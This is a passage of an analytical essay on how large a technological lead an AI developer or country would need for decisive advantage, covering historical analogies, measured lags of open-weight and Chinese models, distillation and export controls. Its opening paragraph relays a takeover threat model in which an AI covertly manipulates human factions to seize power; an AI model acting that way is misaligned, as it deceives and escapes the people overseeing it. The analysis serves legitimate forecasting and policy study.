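Commenters in the reading group under KatjaGrace's post also argued about how much of the Spanish success was due to technology. One offered the conquests of Mexico and Peru as a model of decisive advantage, since a few hundred men defeated an empire in each. Others pointed out that the Spaniards took rulers hostage, brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and gained many local allies. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them or covertly manipulating events. This is a fair reply, but it makes the necessary lead depend on how divided the defenders are, since a united opponent might withstand an attacker whose technology would be enough to defeat a divided one.

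If the Germany of 1939 had been moved to 1910, it would have lost its foreign suppliers, including the Soviet Union, which in reality sent it important materials until 1941. Tsarist Russia couldn't have sold it the same goods, and the factories of 1910 couldn't have made fuel and steel in the quantity and quality that its tanks and aircraft required. Germany had also entered the war without enough fuel and munitions in reserve to complete the conquest of western Europe, so its tanks might have won every battle until they ran out of fuel.

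Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's claim could answer that Germany would overrun western Europe before the stocks ran out and adapt the captured industry within a year or two. That may be true, but it depends on how long the stocks would last and how long the conquest would take, and we can't work out either from the size of the technological lead alone.

A country that pulled 30 years ahead in its own time would avoid part of this problem, because it would have built up its supporting industries along the way. But a project whose AI produced decades' worth of new designs within months would, like the transported Germany, have to make its weapons with the materials, machine tools and suppliers of an earlier period, unless its AI could replace those quickly too.

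Afghanistan is a rough modern test of what a technological lead can achieve, though the lead is hard to measure in years. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the major weapons in the country dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s. The Taliban lost the capital within weeks but returned to power 20 years later. The United States used its advantage to win battles but did not gain lasting control, which world domination would require everywhere.

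No state ever had a 30-year lead over all the others, so Kokotajlo's claim compares countries that never faced each other. He concedes that several leading nations always kept one another in check. As he recalls, England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. He expects an AI project to leak less than a whole economy does, and he shortens the 30 years in proportion to how much faster he expects progress to be.

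### How large a lead the cases support

The cases give no single threshold. The American nuclear monopoly suggests that four years was too short for a decisive attack on a great power without nuclear weapons, at the rate the United States built bombs. A much faster builder might have needed less time. No lead in these cases proved decisive against an opponent that could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States had MIRVs five years before the Soviet Union, the longest lead in Bostrom's table, but Soviet missiles could destroy American cities throughout that period.

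These six races are too few and too closely related to show that short leads are harmless. All of them were part of one rivalry between two countries. Two concerned nuclear bombs, and the other four concerned rockets and what rockets can carry. Satellites and human spaceflight brought prestige, but neither was a weapon that could have defeated an opponent.

Suppose, generously, that the six leads were independent and that each had a one-in-five chance of bringing world domination. The chance that none of them did would still be 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. The lack of any success is therefore weak evidence even against a fairly high risk, and it is weaker still because no leader in the table seriously tried.

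The cases are also unrepresentative. Bostrom's table leaves out any technology that a second country never managed to copy. Aschenbrenner chose the Gulf War because it was one-sided, and wars in which the better-equipped side struggled would suggest that a 20-year lead is worth less. In all of these cases, people did the research on both sides, and the speed of human engineers and factories determined how long it took to field a weapon and to counter it. If AI speeds up research much more than construction, the nuclear monopoly will be a better guide than Kokotajlo's 30 years, because the leader will again have a working design long before it has enough weapons.

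## How far other AI developers trail the frontier

The followers' lag, L in the timetable, is easier to measure in AI than it was in the nuclear arms race, because developers release new models every few weeks and testers score them on the same benchmarks. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. In the timetable's starting case, the leader needed a lead of more than seven months, so whether its lead is long enough depends on which estimate is right. Much of the variation between estimates comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

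### Measuring a lag

A follower's lag is the time between the date a closed model first reached a given score and the date the follower reached it. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.60 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025 with 153.45, so the lag is 153 days, or about five months.

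But Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Kimi K2.6's 151.60, so Google could presumably have built a slightly weaker model somewhat earlier. Someone could instead count from a closed model that Kimi K2.6 had overtaken, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.00. A compromise is to draw a straight line between the two closed models' scores and use the date when it crosses 151.60.

| Where the count starts | Date | Lag of Kimi K2.6 in months |
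|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
| The line between the two closed models | 24 September 2025 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, which scored lower | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 |

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes the same choice. Counting from the next model above or below gives a lag that is too short or too long, and scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both groups and compare those. Most published estimates count from the model above, so they tend to come out short.

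The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range is 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the two-point difference between the models may be noise.

The lag of open models also grows by a day each day until the next strong one appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later Moonshot model. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November 2026, K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By 3 December, with no better open model out, the lag was 93 days. If the next one took until early February, the lag would reach about five months before falling again. A lag measured on the day of an open release is therefore at its smallest.

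### Looking backward and looking forward

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched several of o1-preview's benchmark scores with the open-weight model R1 on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), a study by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, uses this pair to distinguish two measures of the lag. The backward-looking lag is the time since closed models were as good as today's best open ones, and the forward-looking lag is the time open models will take to match today's best closed ones. The backward-looking lag in January 2025 and the forward-looking lag in September 2024 were both 4.3 months, but nobody could know the forward-looking lag until R1 was released.

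The timetable depends on the forward-looking lag, because L starts on the day the leader's AI can first design the weapon. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking, because only those can be measured up to the present. The two lags are equal if lags stay constant, but if lags are growing, the backward-looking figure is too small, because it counts a gap that is still open only for the time it has lasted so far, or not at all.

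On WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks, R1 never caught up with the closed reasoning models, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* Neither did an improved version of R1 or the other Chinese models that followed. No open model had matched o1-preview's September 2024 advance 11 months later, so the forward-looking lag on this benchmark was at least that long, compared with 4.3 months on several others where R1 had closed the gap.

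### Epoch's estimates for open-weight models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average capability gap was seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap for a while in 2024, scoring about as well as the best closed model.

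In May 2026, Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the period since January and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points. Epoch describes the lag as slightly larger than before. The increase may not be real, because the two analyses average differently. The first averages over levels of the index, measuring how long open models took to reach each one. The second averages over calendar days, so it includes the waiting time between open releases.

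The eight-point gap suggests a lag longer than four months. Epoch AI found that progress on the index became nearly twice as fast in April 2024, and the best score has since risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, eight points take 6.4 months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's generous definition of catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, so it can count as having caught up while its best estimate is still a few points lower. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimate, the average lag rose to six months, close to what the eight points imply.

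Six months is the better estimate of L from this analysis. The generous rule makes sense for deciding whether two models are demonstrably different, but it is less suitable for estimating L, because a closed model that is probably better gives its owner a probable advantage even if the difference can't be proven.

Epoch also re-estimates old scores, so the gap between two models can change even when the models have not. In October 2025, Epoch compared the seven-point gap to the one between GPT-5, which then scored 150.0, and an earlier OpenAI model, o3, which scored about 144. By May 2026, Epoch had raised o3's score to 147.3, leaving less than three points between the two.

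Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, cites the three-month average lag as evidence that the United States can't rely on exclusive breakthroughs and must compete on how fast it puts AI to use. His emphasis on fielding fits the timetable well. But the three-month figure depends on Epoch's generous rule and covers only released, general-purpose models.

### Public and private benchmarks

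*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks instead of one index. For each benchmark, the WeirdML team set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model passed each threshold the first open model did. This gave them about 110 measurements. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and have grown since.

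The WeirdML team's explanation is that developers of open models fail to filter all the benchmark questions out of their training data, tune their models to do well on known tests, or both. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. The WeirdML team suspects that the gap on real work is even larger, because the big closed labs have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers, but calls this speculation.

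Several of the biases the team lists would make the gap on private benchmarks look too large. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Closed laboratories also usually have more models in each test, which gives them more chances to reach a given score early by luck. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category, where open models lag most, are private. The team thinks secrecy is the more important factor, but without a public reasoning benchmark for comparison, they can't rule out that open models are worse at reasoning.

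The method also gives longer lags than measuring only at the top score, because an open model that passes several score levels at once gets a separate measurement for each. One commenter asked what would happen if DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, did well on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. It could close gaps of five months at the higher levels and eight or nine months at the lower ones, and all of them might count. This affects both public and private benchmarks, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

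The lag measured on private tests is probably the better guide to the timetable, even if these biases have inflated it, because defenders facing a new weapon would be working on a problem that no public test contains. In the starting case, the defenders finish in time if the lag is four to six months, but not if it is eight to ten.

The choice of test can matter even more for a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind the first closed model with the same score, the smallest gap in that record. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the same model and put it about eight months behind. Estimates for two earlier open models differ just as widely.

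| Open-weight model | A short estimate | A long estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | No lag (Epoch AI) | More than a year, to match GPT-4 on WeirdML |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 4.3 months, on several benchmarks | Never matched o1-preview's advance on WeirdML |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) | About 8 months (CAISI) |

A follower can evidently be close behind on one kind of task and far behind on another. The lag that matters for a decisive technology is on the tasks needed to design the countermeasure, and no benchmark here measures those directly.

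### Is the lag shrinking?

On Artificial Analysis's index, open models' lag behind the frontier fell from about ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for the best open model in June 2026, according to yaroslavvb's figures. That June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the declining lag, which reached zero on the date in his title. He didn't take the forecast entirely seriously. When he repeated the analysis for 18 separate benchmarks from the same company, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months.

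Raschka published his own measurements on 3 December 2026. He used a different index from Artificial Analysis, one meant for comparing models over time, and found a lag of 93 days. The lag had been 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. These figures show no clear trend.

Part of the disagreement comes from applying one set of tests to models of very different ages. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call this a mistake because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. A test hard enough to distinguish between 2026 models gives 2023 models such low scores that their ranking is partly due to chance, as yaroslavvb acknowledges. A trend that starts from those scores is unreliable.

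Other estimates from autumn 2026 put the lag longer than Raschka's does. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September test of visual and spatial reasoning that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag on cyber tasks.

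Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a forecast that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, from three to six, as their developers lose access to rented chips and American companies make distillation harder. The article also says Epoch found a six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence between an open Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and a closed American one, but this appears to be Barry's result for cyber tasks.

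The evidence therefore doesn't establish a trend in either direction. Most of it fits a constant lag of about half a year on unfamiliar tasks, with large swings whenever a strong model comes out. For example, DeepSeek V3 was nearly ten months behind in December 2024, and the company's R1 was about four months behind in January 2025.

### Chinese and American developers

Most discussions of a decisive lead treat China as the follower, although the lag of open-weight models is convenient to measure. Epoch AI found that since 2023 every model at the frontier of its index had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest gap was behind GPT-4, which a Chinese model passed in May 2024.

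The seven-month Chinese lag is twice the 3.5 months that Epoch gives for open-weight models, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason for the difference is that Meta, an American company, made the open model that closed the gap in 2024. Another is that Epoch used a stricter rule for the Chinese estimate, counting two models as equal only if their scores were within one point. Under the same rule, the Chinese lag may be no longer than the open-weight lag.

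When Epoch published the comparison around the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. Based on the scores in Epoch's later table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 on 27 January 2026, a little over nine months after o3's release. Epoch's average counts the lag on each day, so it already included part of this gap before Kimi K2.5 closed it.

Other reports make China look much closer. Stanford University's AI Index found the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart in performance, which Caixin Global (2026) summarizes as near parity. A percentage gap can't be converted into time without knowing how fast the score rises. A gap of 2.7 percent represents six and a half months of progress if the best score improves by 5 percent a year, but about one month if it improves by 30 percent.

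Percentages can also make a trailing model look closer to the frontier than it is, because many scales have an arbitrary zero. In Epoch's table of May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6 has 95 percent of that score, but Llama 2-70B, a model from July 2023 that is no longer competitive, still has 71 percent.

### The leading closed laboratories

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to one another than open-weight or Chinese developers are to them. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the leader on ECI changed 17 times, and the median leader led for about seven weeks. In Epoch AI's table, the record passed quickly from one model to the next in the winter of 2025–26.

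| Released | Model with the highest score | Developer | ECI | Days until the next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.45 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.19 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.89 | 14 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.63 | 14 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.73 | 49 |
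| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.35 | |

Each record beat the last by less than two points, which is well within the uncertainty of the scores, so several of these leads may have been ties. Anthropic doesn't appear in the table, but its Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored only 0.6 points less. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached a level on 16 April that Google had passed 56 days earlier. Meta's Muse Spark was 62 days behind by the same measure.

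The leading developers were still close in November 2026. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its most expensive setting, but that the leading models tied at 62 at a more reasonable setting. Tom's Hardware lists scores from that time of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model.

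How long a lead lasts depends on who counts as a follower. An American company that wanted to overpower everyone, including its domestic rivals, would have had a lead of about two months over the nearest one. The United States had a longer lead over China, but to use all of it, the government would need to control whichever company was ahead or get the companies to cooperate. A defender without its own AI might rent the second-best closed model, which would shorten its lag to weeks if the model's owner and the owner's government allowed it.

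### Possession and release

All of these measurements use the dates when developers announced or released their models, but a developer has its model earlier and can start designing a weapon with it then. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that leading laboratories may have stronger models than the ones they release. Epoch gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons for holding a model back.

The delay can last months. Epoch's table dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Kimi K2.5 passed o3's score nine months after the release and 13 months after the announcement. OpenAI may have improved o3 between those dates, so part of the four-month gap could reflect real progress. But OpenAI had the model before it announced it.

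AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, showed one of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had observed. Anthropic gave selected organizations access but did not release the model to the public. In the same month, Opus 4.7's score made Anthropic look eight weeks behind Google. Judging Anthropic by its public models would therefore have put the leaders in the wrong order, at least in cyber capability.

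Anthropic's next major public model, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo matched it on Raschka's index on 1 December, 175 days later. If Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had in April, was already as capable as Fable 5, the lag was closer to eight months than six.

Some systems are never included in the measurements. Epoch's table lists the AI Co-Mathematician, which Google DeepMind described in May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no ECI score, so it can't affect the measured frontier, however capable it is. The table also labels some GPT-5.5 results as tests of a pre-release version, so OpenAI had a working model and had shared it with at least one outside tester before the official release date.

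Developers that trail the frontier also hold models back. The research firm RedMonk, as reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, found that the delay between announcing an open model and publishing its weights has generally grown, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to commercial ones. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, took 96 days for Llama 3.1 and never published those of the larger Behemoth. If a developer waits three months to publish its weights, its lag behind the frontier is three months shorter than the release date suggests.

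The lag between the dates when each side had a given capability is therefore

lag in possession = lag in release + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If the leader released its model five months before the follower, but had held it for three months while the follower held its own for one, the true lag is seven months. If both test for two months before every release, the delays cancel and the gap between release dates equals the true lag.

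The leader's and followers' release delays are unlikely to cancel out when the leader has a model that could design a decisive weapon. The leader would have strong reason to keep that model secret, while a follower that sells cheap access or gives its weights away needs to release quickly to attract users. Secrecy would also leave the followers less to copy, as in Gan's model, so the measured lags probably understate the lead in that case.

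## Why followers catch up and what could slow them

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). Yet Chinese developers have trailed the frontier by an average of only seven months. They would probably be much further behind if they had to repeat all of the leaders' research. Ho points out that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and a follower that learns which ones worked can skip many of the failures. A leader could cut off some sources of this knowledge more easily than others.

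### Published methods and proof that something works

Followers can apply a method once its developer publishes it, and sometimes they can reproduce one from incomplete information. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although Ho describes the public information about it as limited.

A follower with little compute may gain less from a method than the developer that invented it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho describes how the research group MIT FutureTech compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. The group reports in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that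 innovations like this, whose savings grow with scale, account for most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. But its biggest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the models it draws conclusions about, so the pattern may not hold at that scale.

Followers can also benefit just from knowing that something works. When OpenAI announced o1, it showed a graph of the model's performance rising with the compute it used on each answer. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rival laboratories now knew which of many possible lines of research to fund. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had shown it was possible. DeepSeek's R1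 followed within months. Ho's colleagues estimate that training it took a tenth of the compute used to train o1, though they call the o1 figure speculative.

To prevent this, a leader would have to hide the capability as well as the method. If a navy tracked down even one hidden submarine, its rivals might learn that it can be done.

Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out how it did so. On their combined score, R1 closed most of the gap to o1, and an updated version closed the rest in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out. Claude Opus 4.5 began the next cycle, and Kimi K2.6 passed it only 4.8 months later. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each generation of models, but they base this on only three generations. They also report that an open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which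 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests. If GPT-5.2 is used instead of Opus 4.5, the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

A follower that understood a breakthrough immediately would still be behind the leader. Ho notes that it would have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving.

### Distillation through paid access

A follower needs many answers from the leader's model to distill it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three, and Fortune (2026) reported the figures as Anthropic's allegations.

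According to Ho, about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

The benefit of distillation depends heavily on the task. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97 percent. On AIME, a harder mathematics contest, it scored 29 percent against R1's 80. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and a distilled model of nearly that size scored 73 percent on AIME.

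Ho thinks distillation could let a follower match a model across a broad range of tasks with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. He calls the evidence patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers used other improvements too, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. Another hint is that people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's "mini" models do considerably worse on some tests, though, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. Ho adds that models learn to reason over long tasks largely by trial and error, so a follower would still need to run that training itself.

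Officials and outside researchers disagree about how good distilled copies are. The White House claimed in an April 2026 memorandum that models distilled without permission are worse than the originals and look comparable only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the cyber abilities of Zhipu AI's GLM 5.1. A distilled model can beat its teacher if the follower adds good training of its own. But a later model in the series, GLM-5.3, was still at least half a year behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index.

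American companies distill Chinese models too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, which used text generated by Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its own model. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 openly, so Thinking Machines didn't need fraudulent accounts.

A leader can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are and limiting how much they use, but this would also lose it some honest customers. Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse in general against keeping their products easy to access.

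### Staff and stolen secrets

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge of which ideas worked. Ho mentions moves from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI. Meta also lost researchers to Mistral before releasing Llama 2 in 2023. Cloutier and colleagues write that by December of that year, Mistral's Mixtral model was helping open models approach the level of GPT-4.

But staff also move from followers to leaders, and the richest companies can pay the most. Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there. Job moves therefore spread knowledge among developers without clearly favoring the followers.

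Theft could shorten the lag much more. A follower that stole a model's weights could run the leader's current AI immediately if it had the chips. Stolen research notes would spare the follower some experiments, but it would still have to train a model, much as the Soviet Union still had to build a bomb after spying on the Manhattan Project.

### The falling cost of a given capability

Even without copying a particular rival, followers gain as training becomes cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this in two steps. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) computing operations, and the training algorithm turns b operations into performance f_a(b). Performance is therefore

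p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Better chips provide more compute per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from the same compute, so a given level of performance costs less each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took the same amount of compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

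The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. But the biggest investors also benefit from the performance effect, so they reach each new level first and have moved past it by the time others get there. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear in the same order, first among the biggest investors and later among the others.

The value of a lead may depend on the task. If a task has a natural ceiling, followers eventually reach it too. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so having the best one is now worth little. In direct competition, however, even a small advantage can bring most of the reward, as it might in financial trading. A race between a weapon and its countermeasure could resemble either case. Submarines may become so quiet that better sensors don't help, or a slightly better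 sensor may be enough to find them.

The yearly reduction in required compute is hard to measure, and estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold. The lower estimates agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of them, from Epoch AI, Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues, and all three are about three- or fourfold a year. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much higher range in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

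| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute or cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech | 2.2-fold | Better algorithms, without better data |
| Epoch AI (2024) | 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3-fold | The cost of running open models, excluding cheaper hardware |
| Ho (2026) | 10-fold, probably between 2 and 50 | All training |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Training compute for a given score, 2023 to 2025 |

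MIRI's estimate is higher partly because it measures how quickly later developers can reach an existing capability with less compute. These developers can use distillation, artificial training data and the knowledge that the capability is possible. Most of the lower estimates leave out some of these advantages. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) instead measures the cost of using a model, which fell five- to tenfold a year, including the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. MIRI's measure is the relevant one for a follower trying to reach the leader's level.

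Its answer is much less certain. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI found the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the decline in compute. The rates ranged from twofold a year at one score to 30,000-fold a year at another, with a median of 16-fold. The figure of 60 is a rounded average that gives some scores more weight than others, and it would be about 25 without the 30,000-fold result. MIRI's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

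A comparison by MIRI suggests that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls quickly. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after an older Qwen model and beat it on a range of tests with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a fortyfold reduction a year. But MIRI chose two models that were unusually efficient for their time.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the method exaggerates the rate. Developers have increasingly trained their models to do well on benchmarks, and newer models often use more compute when answering, which the training figures leave out. Even so, he thinks threefold is too low an estimate for catching up. For one test case, he predicted that the necessary compute would fall thirteenfold in the year to September 2026, while MIRI predicted twentyfold. An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI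 Benchmarks* (2025) applies a method much like MIRI's to another index and finds a median of about tenfold, with results ranging from twofold to 400-fold.

Tenfold is a reasonable working figure. To see what it implies for L, suppose that capability depends only on compute and efficiency, and that the leader has R times the follower's compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of E each year and the follower's own compute grows by a factor of C, the lag in years is

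L = log R / log(E × C).

Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, which makes C about 4.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (E) | Lag if the leader has 10 times the compute | Lag if it has 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 months | 22 months |
| 10 | 7.5 months | 15 months |
| 20 | 6 months | 13 months |
| 60 | 5 months | 10 months |

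The lags in the middle column are close to those testers have measured, but this only weakly confirms the formula because so many of its inputs are uncertain. If distillation lets a follower manage with a third of the compute, the formula implies that the lag shortens by roughly three and a half months at E = 10 and five months at E = 3. This may count part of the benefit twice, because the efficiency estimates already include some distilled models.

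### Concentrated compute and export controls

A leader can lengthen the lag by getting more compute or keeping followers from getting it. Notes published by PodRocket, a podcast directory, cite an Epoch estimate that Google has about 25 percent of AI compute, Meta and OpenAI 11 percent each, and Anthropic 6 percent. Each has far more than any Chinese laboratory. The writer of the notes spoke to most of the leading Chinese laboratories and found that many were short of resources and had no immediate way to train on the American scale.

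Compute does not fully determine who leads. Anthropic has sometimes been ahead of Google, even though Google has four times as much compute, an advantage that would be worth four or five months in the formula. This may be partly because Google needs much of its compute for other products and for customers who rent it.

To preserve its advantage over China, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for stricter export controls and for action against distillation, and claims that together they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both policies because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

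An analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans projects that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But Chinese companies still get access to some restricted chips despite export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and the Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

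A lead in Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months is possible, but only if controls nearly stop the growth of Chinese compute or Chinese developers improve efficiency much more slowly. Anthropic cites a study estimating that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With R = 11 and E = 10, the formula gives a lag of only eight months if Chinese compute keeps growing fourfold a year. The lag would be about 12 months if Chinese compute stopped growing, and about 26 months if efficiency also improved only threefold a year.

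Ho, who doesn't sell AI models, also doubts that Chinese developers will close much of the gap in the next two or three years. He is less sure about the longer term, when China may make better chips. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening. But Chinese executives want to buy more chips, which gives them a reason to complain about a shortage.

### Secrecy against commerce

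Followers can't distill a model they have no access to. Leaders have already held models back for months. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. But holding a model back means giving up revenue, and it is unclear whether a leader would do that for long enough to matter.

Davidson thinks this would be difficult for a whole country. He asks whether the nation that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world economically without attacking anyone. The objection he finds most convincing is that other countries would copy its technology. American AI could design better robots, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. A German manufacturer might rent the AI and follow its instructions to build the robots in Germany, where local engineers would learn how they worked. Both companies would benefit from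 each deal. The United States would lose some of its lead, but the American company wouldn't bear that loss, and if it refused the deal, a competitor would accept it.

The government would therefore have to stop many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the others only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this could happen if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries, an effort that has partly begun with the chip controls.

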